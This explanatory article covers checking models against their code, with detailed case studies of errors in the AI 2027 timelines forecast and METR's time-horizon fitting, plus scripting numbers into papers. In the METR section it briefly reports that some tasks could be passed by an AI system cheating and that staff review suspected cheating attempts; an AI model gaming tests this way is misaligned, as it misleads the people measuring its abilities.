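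Repeated audits can also disagree. GPT-5.6-Sol checked the same 39 tables and figures three times for the conference study and flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them for the authors to act on, so it is worth running an automated check more than once. It is also worth asking the authors about a finding before publishing it, because a mismatch is usually an honest mistake and the checker is sometimes wrong.

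### Tracing a claim by hand

A person can check a small risk model in about an afternoon with a text editor and the released code. They first list every claim about what the modellers computed, including claims without numbers. For the invented model, the list would include the 1,000 attacks, the three distributions, the independence of the steps, the single mean loss drawn for each year and the word "expected".

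The checker then finds the line of code that implements each claim and writes its location beside the claim. If there is no such line, the checker should search other files and imported libraries before calling it a code omission. Checking the code against the manuscript is just as important. For every line that can change the result, the checker looks for a sentence that mentions it, which would reveal the $1 million cap.

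The next step is to rerun the code with the published settings. The conference checklist is a good template because it covers the location of each result in the paper, the command that produces it, the expected output and the acceptable difference. For a simulation run with a new seed, the acceptable difference depends on the Monte Carlo error.

But following the authors' instructions can also narrow the search for discrepancies. One conference paper came with a checklist that gave a command for assembling a table from saved results. The command reproduced the table correctly, and all three agents that had the checklist used it and looked no further. An agent without the checklist traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper.

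The last step is to change one input at a time, keeping the same seed, and see whether the output moves as the text implies. Each of the three mismatches in the invented model fails a different test:

| Change to the input | Result if the code matches the text | Result with the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the log standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 | Rises from $18.5 million to $44 million | Stays at $6 million, because the code uses the median |
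| Double the median loss to $200,000 | Doubles | Rises by only 58%, because of the cap |
| Lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0 | Falls from $21 million to $18.5 million | Does not move, because the code never uses the correlation |

If changing a setting leaves the result identical to the last digit, it usually means that the program never reads the setting. It may also mean that another file contains a second copy of the parameter.

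These tests cannot catch an error that multiplies every result by the same factor. If the code counted each attack twice, the expected loss would be $37 million, and it would still double when the median loss doubled. The checker can find that error only by comparing the program's result with the exact value, $18.5 million.

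## The AI 2027 timelines forecast and its code

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes online as titotal did this kind of check on *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 by the research group AI Futures Project. The forecast is a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate programming in early 2027 and then improve themselves to superintelligence within about a year. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. One of its five research supplements forecasts when AI will take over coding and includes a public program of about 300 lines.

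That supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Lifland and Jurkovic each entered estimates, and the forecasting company FutureSearch supplied a third set for one of the two methods. The table gives the median arrival year, with the 80% range in brackets.

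| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | — |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Adjusted for outside factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explains that the story's date was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The date did not come directly from this program. The timelines forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, but many readers took the modelling as the reason to believe the date.

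### Two methods

Both methods are Monte Carlo simulations. Time-horizon extension starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best public system in March 2025 had a time horizon of 15 minutes. The program draws a doubling time for this horizon, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. It also draws the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median for that horizon was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years, because Lifland expected METR's tasks to be easier than real projects.

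Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 working months takes about 10 doublings, or 45 months at a constant 4.5 months each. Reaching Lifland's 10 years takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. The program adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and adjusts for companies having better models in-house than they have released. It then shortens the total, on the assumption that AI tools will increasingly speed up AI research.

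The second method, which the authors preferred, starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. It then adds time for seven gaps between those tasks and the real job, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland's median for the largest gap, longer projects, was 18 months, and his medians for the other six ranged from 1.4 to 6.9 months. The calculation for longer projects uses the same doubling rules as the first method.

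### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. If the count starts in April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

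The starting level does not affect the 45 months. A Reddit user tested this by changing the initial horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The arithmetic below explains both results. It uses Lifland's requirement of 10 years and leaves out any speed-up from AI tools.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
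|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lowering the starting time horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the superexponential runs by only eight months but the constant-doubling runs by more than 13 years, which makes the median date later.

The forecasters replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They think doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, so a system with a far shorter horizon should also take far longer to complete its first doubling. In the nanosecond case, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the climb back to 15 minutes about 160 years. This is a fair defence of the idea, but the program treated the starting horizon and the first doubling time as separate inputs, so a user had to know to change both.

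The code matched the text on this point, but the write-up contained almost no equations, and few readers would guess from "10% less time" that the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date.

### The curve fit that never reached the simulation

For the second method, the write-up described fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores so far. The curve reached the level of the best humans, a score of 1.5, in 2026. But titotal found no function in the code that used RE-Bench data. The simulation drew the date for reaching that level from an interval each forecaster had chosen.

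| Source of the date | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit in the write-up | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

At first titotal called this the clearest falsehood in the supplement, believing that the write-up had omitted the chosen intervals. They were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal apologised and withdrew the word. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a forum copy without the later edits, confirms that the intervals were there in April. titotal still objected that the write-up gave the impression that the simulation used the fit.

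Lifland said the fit had "informed" the estimates. The authors also pointed out that a single fit could not have given different forecasters different dates, and that the text beside the intervals gave a reason for departing from it. According to that text, no new record had appeared in early 2025, so the fit probably made progress look slightly too fast. That would justify later dates than the fit's, yet Jurkovic's interval begins and ends earlier. Readers could see which numbers went into the simulation but could not work out how Jurkovic had got from the fit to those dates.

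A smaller problem involved the fit's ceiling, which the authors had set at about 2.0. They wrote that changing it made little difference, but they had tried only values well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the target. They later added the words "within this range" to that claim. None of this changed the published forecast, because the program never used the fit.

### A graph from a different calculation

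A note beside the story showed a curve of time horizons rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. The graph showed the newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes instead of 15 minutes. It also omitted METR's two earliest data points, GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the authors considered those horizons too short to be meaningful. titotal objected that they had dropped GPT-3 at 2 seconds but kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds, and that the curve fit worse with the omitted points included.

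When titotal asked, Lifland confirmed that the forecasting program had not produced the published curve, which was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model. He then plotted real simulation runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, and agreed that the curve did not represent them.

The curve also didn't match its caption. By titotal's reading, the time horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds and a year to double again, a drop of a third. Months later, the authors found a bug in the plotting code that would explain this. The bug made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

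By then Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the story's final text, had posted versions of the graph with new AI models' results as evidence for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. The authors apologised for the graph but argued that it had understated their case, because the typical simulation run had shorter horizons in 2025 than the drawn curve, and the new results would have looked even better against a typical run. This answers the suspicion that they had chosen a flattering curve, but it does not help anyone who had used the graph to judge how well the model fitted the past. The authors have since added real runs and a note about the graph's origin to the version on the website.

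### A missing subtraction

The most consequential error was in the speed-up from AI tools. The program multiplies the pace of research by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and, with Lifland's estimates, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland had meant only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole factor.

| Share of the way to a superhuman coder | Intended factor | Factor in the code |
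|---|---|---|
| Half as far again before the start | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Halfway | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| Arrival | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions give the same values at both ends, so checking the inputs and the final value would not have revealed the mistake. The write-up did not specify how to calculate the values in between, so comparing it with the code line by line would not have revealed it either. The only hint was that the code stored its parameters as the factor minus one.

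When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave an overall research speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. This contradicted Jurkovic's estimate in the write-up that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. At first titotal blamed an unjustified equation, but the authors later traced the problem to the missing subtraction. Correcting this error alone moved the time-horizon model's median arrival date back by about nine months.

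Fixing the bug also made the superexponential runs fit METR's past measurements much better, but it made the exponential runs fit the earliest points worse. The authors attributed the better fit largely to luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publication, and said they would have found the bug if they had.

Outside reviewers had not caught it before publication. The story had many drafts and hundreds of reviewers, but Lifland recalled that almost none of the reviewers looked at the timelines write-up. He had asked the FutureSearch forecasters mainly for parameter values.

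### A revision before its announcement

The model changed while titotal was finishing the critique. Lifland and Jurkovic date the revision to 7 May 2025, but according to titotal it appeared on the website only on 8 June, and Lifland apologised for putting it online without an announcement. With Lifland's estimates, the median moved from 2027 to 2029 for the first method and from 2028 to 2030 for the second.

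The revision treated the 10% figure as uncertain, a change titotal welcomed. It also gave a probability of about 90% that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a delay, and added equations for research labour that the write-up did not yet explain. Most of the critique therefore concerned an outdated version, but readers could still check it because titotal had linked to an archived copy of the April text.

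The supplement now labels its main changes. According to one note, the authors changed the end of an 80% range from 2050 to "after 2050" four days after publication. Several other notes are from December 2025. For example, the authors qualified the word "exponential", because even the runs with constant doublings speed up in calendar time once AI tools accelerate research. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add one in June, partly because he feared readers would dismiss the forecast as useless.

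### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days, agreed that the graph was misleading, and paid titotal $500 under a bounty programme for finding mistakes. They had also argued for superexponential growth on the grounds that companies now release models sooner after training them, and they withdrew this argument. As titotal had shown, a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was, so it is evidence against superexponential growth.

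In their first comment, they wrote that none of this would change their overall median much. Lifland later struck that out and wrote that a significant change was plausible. The full response, in late 2025, gave figures for the time-horizon model with Lifland's estimates. Fixing everything that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and adding a few of the authors' own improvements, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

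A shift of more than two years is large for a forecast whose headline was a particular year. But the forecast's central claim was that 2027 was a serious possibility, and a 30% probability is still serious. Whether to believe the 30% depends on judgements about the model that can't be settled by comparing the text with the code.

The biggest of these is the superexponential curve, which the authors now think they gave too little weight. They argue that an AI system better than humans at every coding task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, because the measure compares it with people. The horizon can only become infinite in finite time if its growth at some point becomes faster than exponential. They also expect planning and error-correction to carry over from one long project to another, so going from a one-year horizon to two years should be easier than going from one minute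 to two.

titotal objected that, late in the curve, the rule implies an AI system would go from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks, too little time for much new computing power or data to arrive. The general form of the 10% rule, fitted to METR's past data, gives an infinite horizon by 2030. Another three-parameter curve fits the same data about equally well and gives a horizon of a few months. Lifland found the alternative less plausible but accepted that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary. He estimated that ruling out the superexponential curve would still leave a chance above 10% for the end of 2027.

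They also disagreed about complexity. In titotal's view, a model with nine or more parameters and only 11 data points could produce almost any date, and people should not base life decisions on it. The forecasters replied that people deciding whether to go to law school already make an implicit guess about AI, and that a flawed explicit model is better than intuition alone. They would otherwise have to adjust for the missing factors in their heads, where nobody could inspect the adjustments. This is a good argument for publishing such a model, but a weaker one for presenting it with the confidence that many readers took from the graphs.

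### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It still extends METR's trend but represents computing power, researchers and the automation of research separately, and it has no RE-Bench stage. An interactive website explains each part with a diagram and lets readers change the parameters, including whether growth is exponential or superexponential. The group acknowledges that only some parameter values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

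With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder. The new one gives December 2031. The group broke down the difference of five years:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI tools before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time-horizon growth | 1 year |
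| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come partly from the missing subtraction and partly from a flaw the group had not noticed before. The old model assumed that improvements in AI software never get harder to find, so if AI tools permanently doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. A reader could have checked the whole write-up against the code without finding this assumption, because the authors did not know they had made it.

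The group also corrected the new model, revising two figures and the text about them on 8 January 2026. The correction made the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder slightly later and the progress after it slightly slower. The opening summary now puts the new dates for full coding automation about three to five years later than the old ones, compared with about three years in an early copy.

### The 2026 updates

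The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) lists each change to the forecast. The forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's data and added three new AI systems. Both Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months; Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

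These changes concern the "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 (mid-2032 in the December post) to mid-2030. A reader can use the list to ask how much of the shift came from new measurements and how much from a forecaster's changed impression, but the post does not give a separate effect for each item.

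In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method is easy to work by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone:

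5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of about May 2028. The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. An internal survey at Anthropic put the uplift at 4, which shortens the wait to 13 months. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and even the upper figure lengthens the wait to 33 months. METR thought its numbers were too low, and the forecasters suspect that Anthropic's employees overestimate the uplift.

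All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their parameters, but they disclose that Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before choosing his. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were fully independent.

The same update reports two more errors. The first was in the code, which assumed that AI research was currently progressing as fast as it would with human researchers alone. This approximation was convenient when AI tools contributed little, but it had begun to make the predicted date for the automated coder too early, so the group replaced it. The second was in the supplementary materials, which implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some forecasters had assumed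 there would be none. The group changed the text, and all the forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before this change, two forecasters' dates might have rested on different assumptions about slowdowns.

The website now opens with the uplift method, and the original time-horizon method is a menu option. Reproducing December's forecast dates therefore requires both the code and the parameters from December. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, noted in August that the model's data series on inputs such as computing power dated from the previous December, and that he now expected more investment than they implied. By late November the AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update.

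## METR's time-horizon estimates and a fitting mistake

The first of AI 2027's two forecasting methods started from METR's estimates of how long a task each AI system can complete. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the code that calculated these estimates. The code had been fitting a slightly different curve from the one METR described, and the correction lowered the main estimates for the newest systems by up to a fifth.

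### What the time horizon measures

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that METR predicts the system will complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its chart soon became a common reference in arguments about AI risk. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others.

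METR uses a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a second to about 30 hours. It pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

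The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are usually much faster on tasks they can do. A system's success rate also varies between tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

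### From passes and fails to a horizon

METR fits a curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 240 minutes and β is 0.6, this gives

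240 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 24 minutes

A system that passes half of four-hour tasks would therefore pass 80% only of tasks that take a person 24 minutes. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be 60 minutes. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon, not measured separately. As a result, a system can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on very hard tasks, as Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026).

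METR says it chooses h and β by maximum likelihood, which picks the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### What the penalty did

The code did something else, as Alexander Barry explains in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If L is the weighted log-likelihood, maximum likelihood makes L as large as possible. The code instead maximised

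10 × L − β²

Subtracting β² penalises steep slopes, so every fitted curve was a little shallower than the data alone would make it. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it on purpose to stop a fit from following noise in a small dataset. Barry writes that pulling the slope towards zero was not well motivated here.

The penalty applies only to the slope, but it also changes the horizon. The data hold the curve roughly in place at the task lengths where a system has most of its informative results, so changing the slope tilts the curve around that point. Suppose a strong system passes 69.7% of one-hour tasks and a weak one passes 30% of one-minute tasks. If the penalty lowers the slope from 0.7 to 0.6 while the fit keeps those success rates fixed, the horizons change as follows.

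| Invented example | Slope 0.7, no penalty | Slope 0.6, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong system, 50% horizon | 197 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Strong system, 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Weak system, 50% horizon | 18 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Weak system, 80% horizon | 2.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The strong system's 50% horizon lies beyond the one-hour tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The weak system's horizon lies on the other side of its data, so a shallower curve shortens it.

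Barry reports the same pattern in METR's real estimates. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and lowered 80% horizons generally. When METR corrected the code on 3 March 2026, recent systems' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Earlier systems' 50% horizons changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more. The penalty is still in the code, but METR made the penalty too small to matter by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which was simpler than rewriting the fitting step.

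### How METR announced the correction

The update log on METR's page has one line for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." METR also posted a thread on X, which its *Progress Report* (2026) links to as "a modelling error correction". Barry's full explanation followed on 20 March. The log, the report and the explanation don't say who noticed the mistake or whether that person worked at METR.

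Kwa, West and colleagues had linked to their analysis code in the original paper, so outsiders had probably been able to read the fitting step for most of a year. Rerunning the code would only have reproduced the published horizons, and the confidence intervals could not have exposed the penalty. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples of families, tasks and attempts from the existing data and refitting the curve to each sample. By Kwa's count, reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 fits, and all of them would have had the same penalty.

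### The error beside the other uncertainties

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the longest of any system METR had measured. The correction lowered the estimate by at most 20%, so the earlier figure was at most about 15 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is far wider than the difference between the two estimates.

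A 20% drop is log₂(1/0.8), or about a third of a doubling. METR had estimated one doubling every 131 days since 2023, so the mistake amounted to about six weeks of progress, and a forecast that extends the trend from the latest point would move by about that much. The confidence interval is much wider, spanning 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months.

Still, an error well inside the interval can matter. The interval mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, which affects all the systems in a similar way. The penalty, however, raised the horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend look slightly too steep.

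Barry also tested other choices METR could reasonably have made. The table gives his estimates for recent systems, mostly Opus 4.6, whose estimate was the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty, once removed | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | — |
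| A different shape of curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others | Down for most recent systems |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | Down about 30%, possibly 0–60% | Up about 20%, possibly 0–50% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Little change |

The shape of the curve matters because the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which AI systems sometimes fail. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve was steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

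Barry also tried a version that gave all systems the same slope, and it predicted results on unseen task families better than any other he tested. Pulling each system's slope towards the average therefore seems to improve predictions, whereas METR's code had pulled it towards zero.

The 40% drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five public engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry thinks the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

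Noise in the task lengths worried him most. He estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With errors that large, the longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates. To gauge the effect, he added noise to the lengths, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a dataset with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though he warns against relying on the exact figure.

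He concludes that reasonable alternatives generally give results inside METR's confidence intervals. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, so the published figures are probably more likely to be too high than too low.

### Two changes and one new label

METR had already changed many of its estimates five weeks before the correction, for a different reason. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved the tests to new software. METR renamed the original estimates "Time Horizon 1.0". It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a system could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of those.

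| Date | Change | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First estimates | 1.0 |
| January 2026 | New task suite and software | 1.1 |
| 3 March 2026 | Penalty made negligible | 1.1 |

GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes between the two versions, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. These changes come from the different tasks, the fresh attempts and, to a small extent, the new software. To check the software separately, METR ran three systems on the new suite under both programs and got nearly the same horizons. The March correction lowered horizons by up to 20% by changing only the calculation, with the same tasks and attempts.

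The trend also depended on the version, with the horizon doubling every 165 days since 2023 on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, in which case "1.1" measures a slightly different quantity from "1.0". Readers can see from the label that the suite changed, but not whether an estimate includes the correction. Estimates labelled 1.1 from February and April use the same tasks but different calculations, so anyone who quotes one needs to give its date as well.

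### What outsiders could recompute

METR publishes its analysis code and a table of every attempt, listing the AI system, the task, how long the task takes humans, and whether the attempt passed. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) used the task lengths alone to point out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, although the best systems of 2025 had horizons in that range.

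*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced METR's formula with a curve that can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. Across 18 systems, the doubling time was 130 days, compared with 121 using METR's formula. Individual horizons changed much more, with GPT-5's at 1.8 hours, about half of what METR published in January. Anyone can rerun the whole analysis with one command.

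Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time humans need, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curves predicted unseen tasks better than a version of METR's model with a shared slope. The new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals for some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, but were close to METR's for the strongest systems.

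They also calculated a score for each system's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI systems have improved even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

The human times are a harder problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated them as uncertain instead of exact, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

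ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If METR had done so, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. Kwa doubts that such errors could change the long-run doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But he passes on a colleague's warning that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because the lengths of most of the long tasks are only estimates.

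Other checks would require the tasks themselves, and only 34 of the 228 are public, presumably because developers could train their systems on the rest if METR released them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a private task has confusing instructions or a faulty scoring program, like those METR repaired in January. METR's staff also review attempts in which a system may have cheated, and change some of the scores. The public table shows the final pass or fail, but an outsider would need a transcript of the attempt to judge whether the reviewer was right, and a transcript would reveal much of the task.

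### The measure in late 2026

By May 2026 the best systems had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities that matter most for automating AI research and describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every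 3.6 months.

AI systems did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are harder to fit into the original method, which needs a program to mark every attempt as a pass or fail.

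## Keeping published claims within what the artifacts support

METR and the AI Futures Project both had to correct figures that many people had already read and quoted. Modellers can prevent some errors by having a program insert the numbers into the manuscript, or at least compare them with the stored outputs. They need to check the wording separately, because they can overstate a result even when every figure is right.

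### Numbers that scripts write

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, typed none of their results by hand. They tested a procedure for auditing whether medical risk models make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Two scripts read the stored results and write each number into a file of macros, which are named placeholders in the typesetting system LaTeX. For the invented attack-chain model, the file might contain these lines:

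```
\newcommand{\ExpectedLoss}{18.5}
\newcommand{\MedianLoss}{4.4}
```

Roy and colleagues then write `\ExpectedLoss` wherever the figure should appear. If they raise the log standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 and rebuild the paper, the figure changes to 44.3 in the abstract, the table and the conclusion. They also print the Git commit and the hash of the settings behind their results, so readers know which run to compare the results with.

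Rebuilding the paper updates the number in a placeholder but not the words around it. If the abstract described the expected loss as below a regulator's limit of $20 million, the rebuilt version would describe $44.3 million as below that limit. An author can also pick the wrong placeholder, such as `\MedianLoss` in a sentence about the expected loss.

### Checking numbers that people type

In a consistency check, authors type the numbers themselves and a script compares them with the stored outputs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) uses one for a mathematical model of how large a contractual penalty courts will enforce when a company promises that people can take over from its AI system. The script recalculates the headline numbers, compares every number in the manuscript with the results, and fails if any differs. Another script compares 44 values in the paper's interactive web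 version with the same results.

A consistency check has to compare each printed number with the specific result it reports. For the invented model, just searching the outputs for 18.5 would be nearly useless, because the 100,000 simulated losses, rounded to one decimal place, include almost every value up to $70 million.

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) studies activation steering, which changes an AI model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal signals. The first version, from July 2026, gave the difference between effects of 1.45 and 0.78 as 0.57, when it is 0.67. The 0.57 was a real result from a different calculation. Pinto later replaced the paper and listed this among eight errata. A script that only checked whether 0.57 appeared in the results would have missed the error, but one that redid the subtraction would have caught it.

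A script can also check some wording. In Pinto's revised version, a script compares each statement that a confidence interval excludes zero with the interval printed beside it.

Numbers can contradict each other even if each has a source. Roth keeps the values behind the text of the leakage study in one file. The paper reports that 95% confidence intervals from a common testing method contained the true value only 55% of the time. But when it divides the datasets into five groups by size, the figure for each group is 56% or 57%. Those figures cannot average 55%, so the two calculations presumably used different sets of results.

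### Errors that pass the checks

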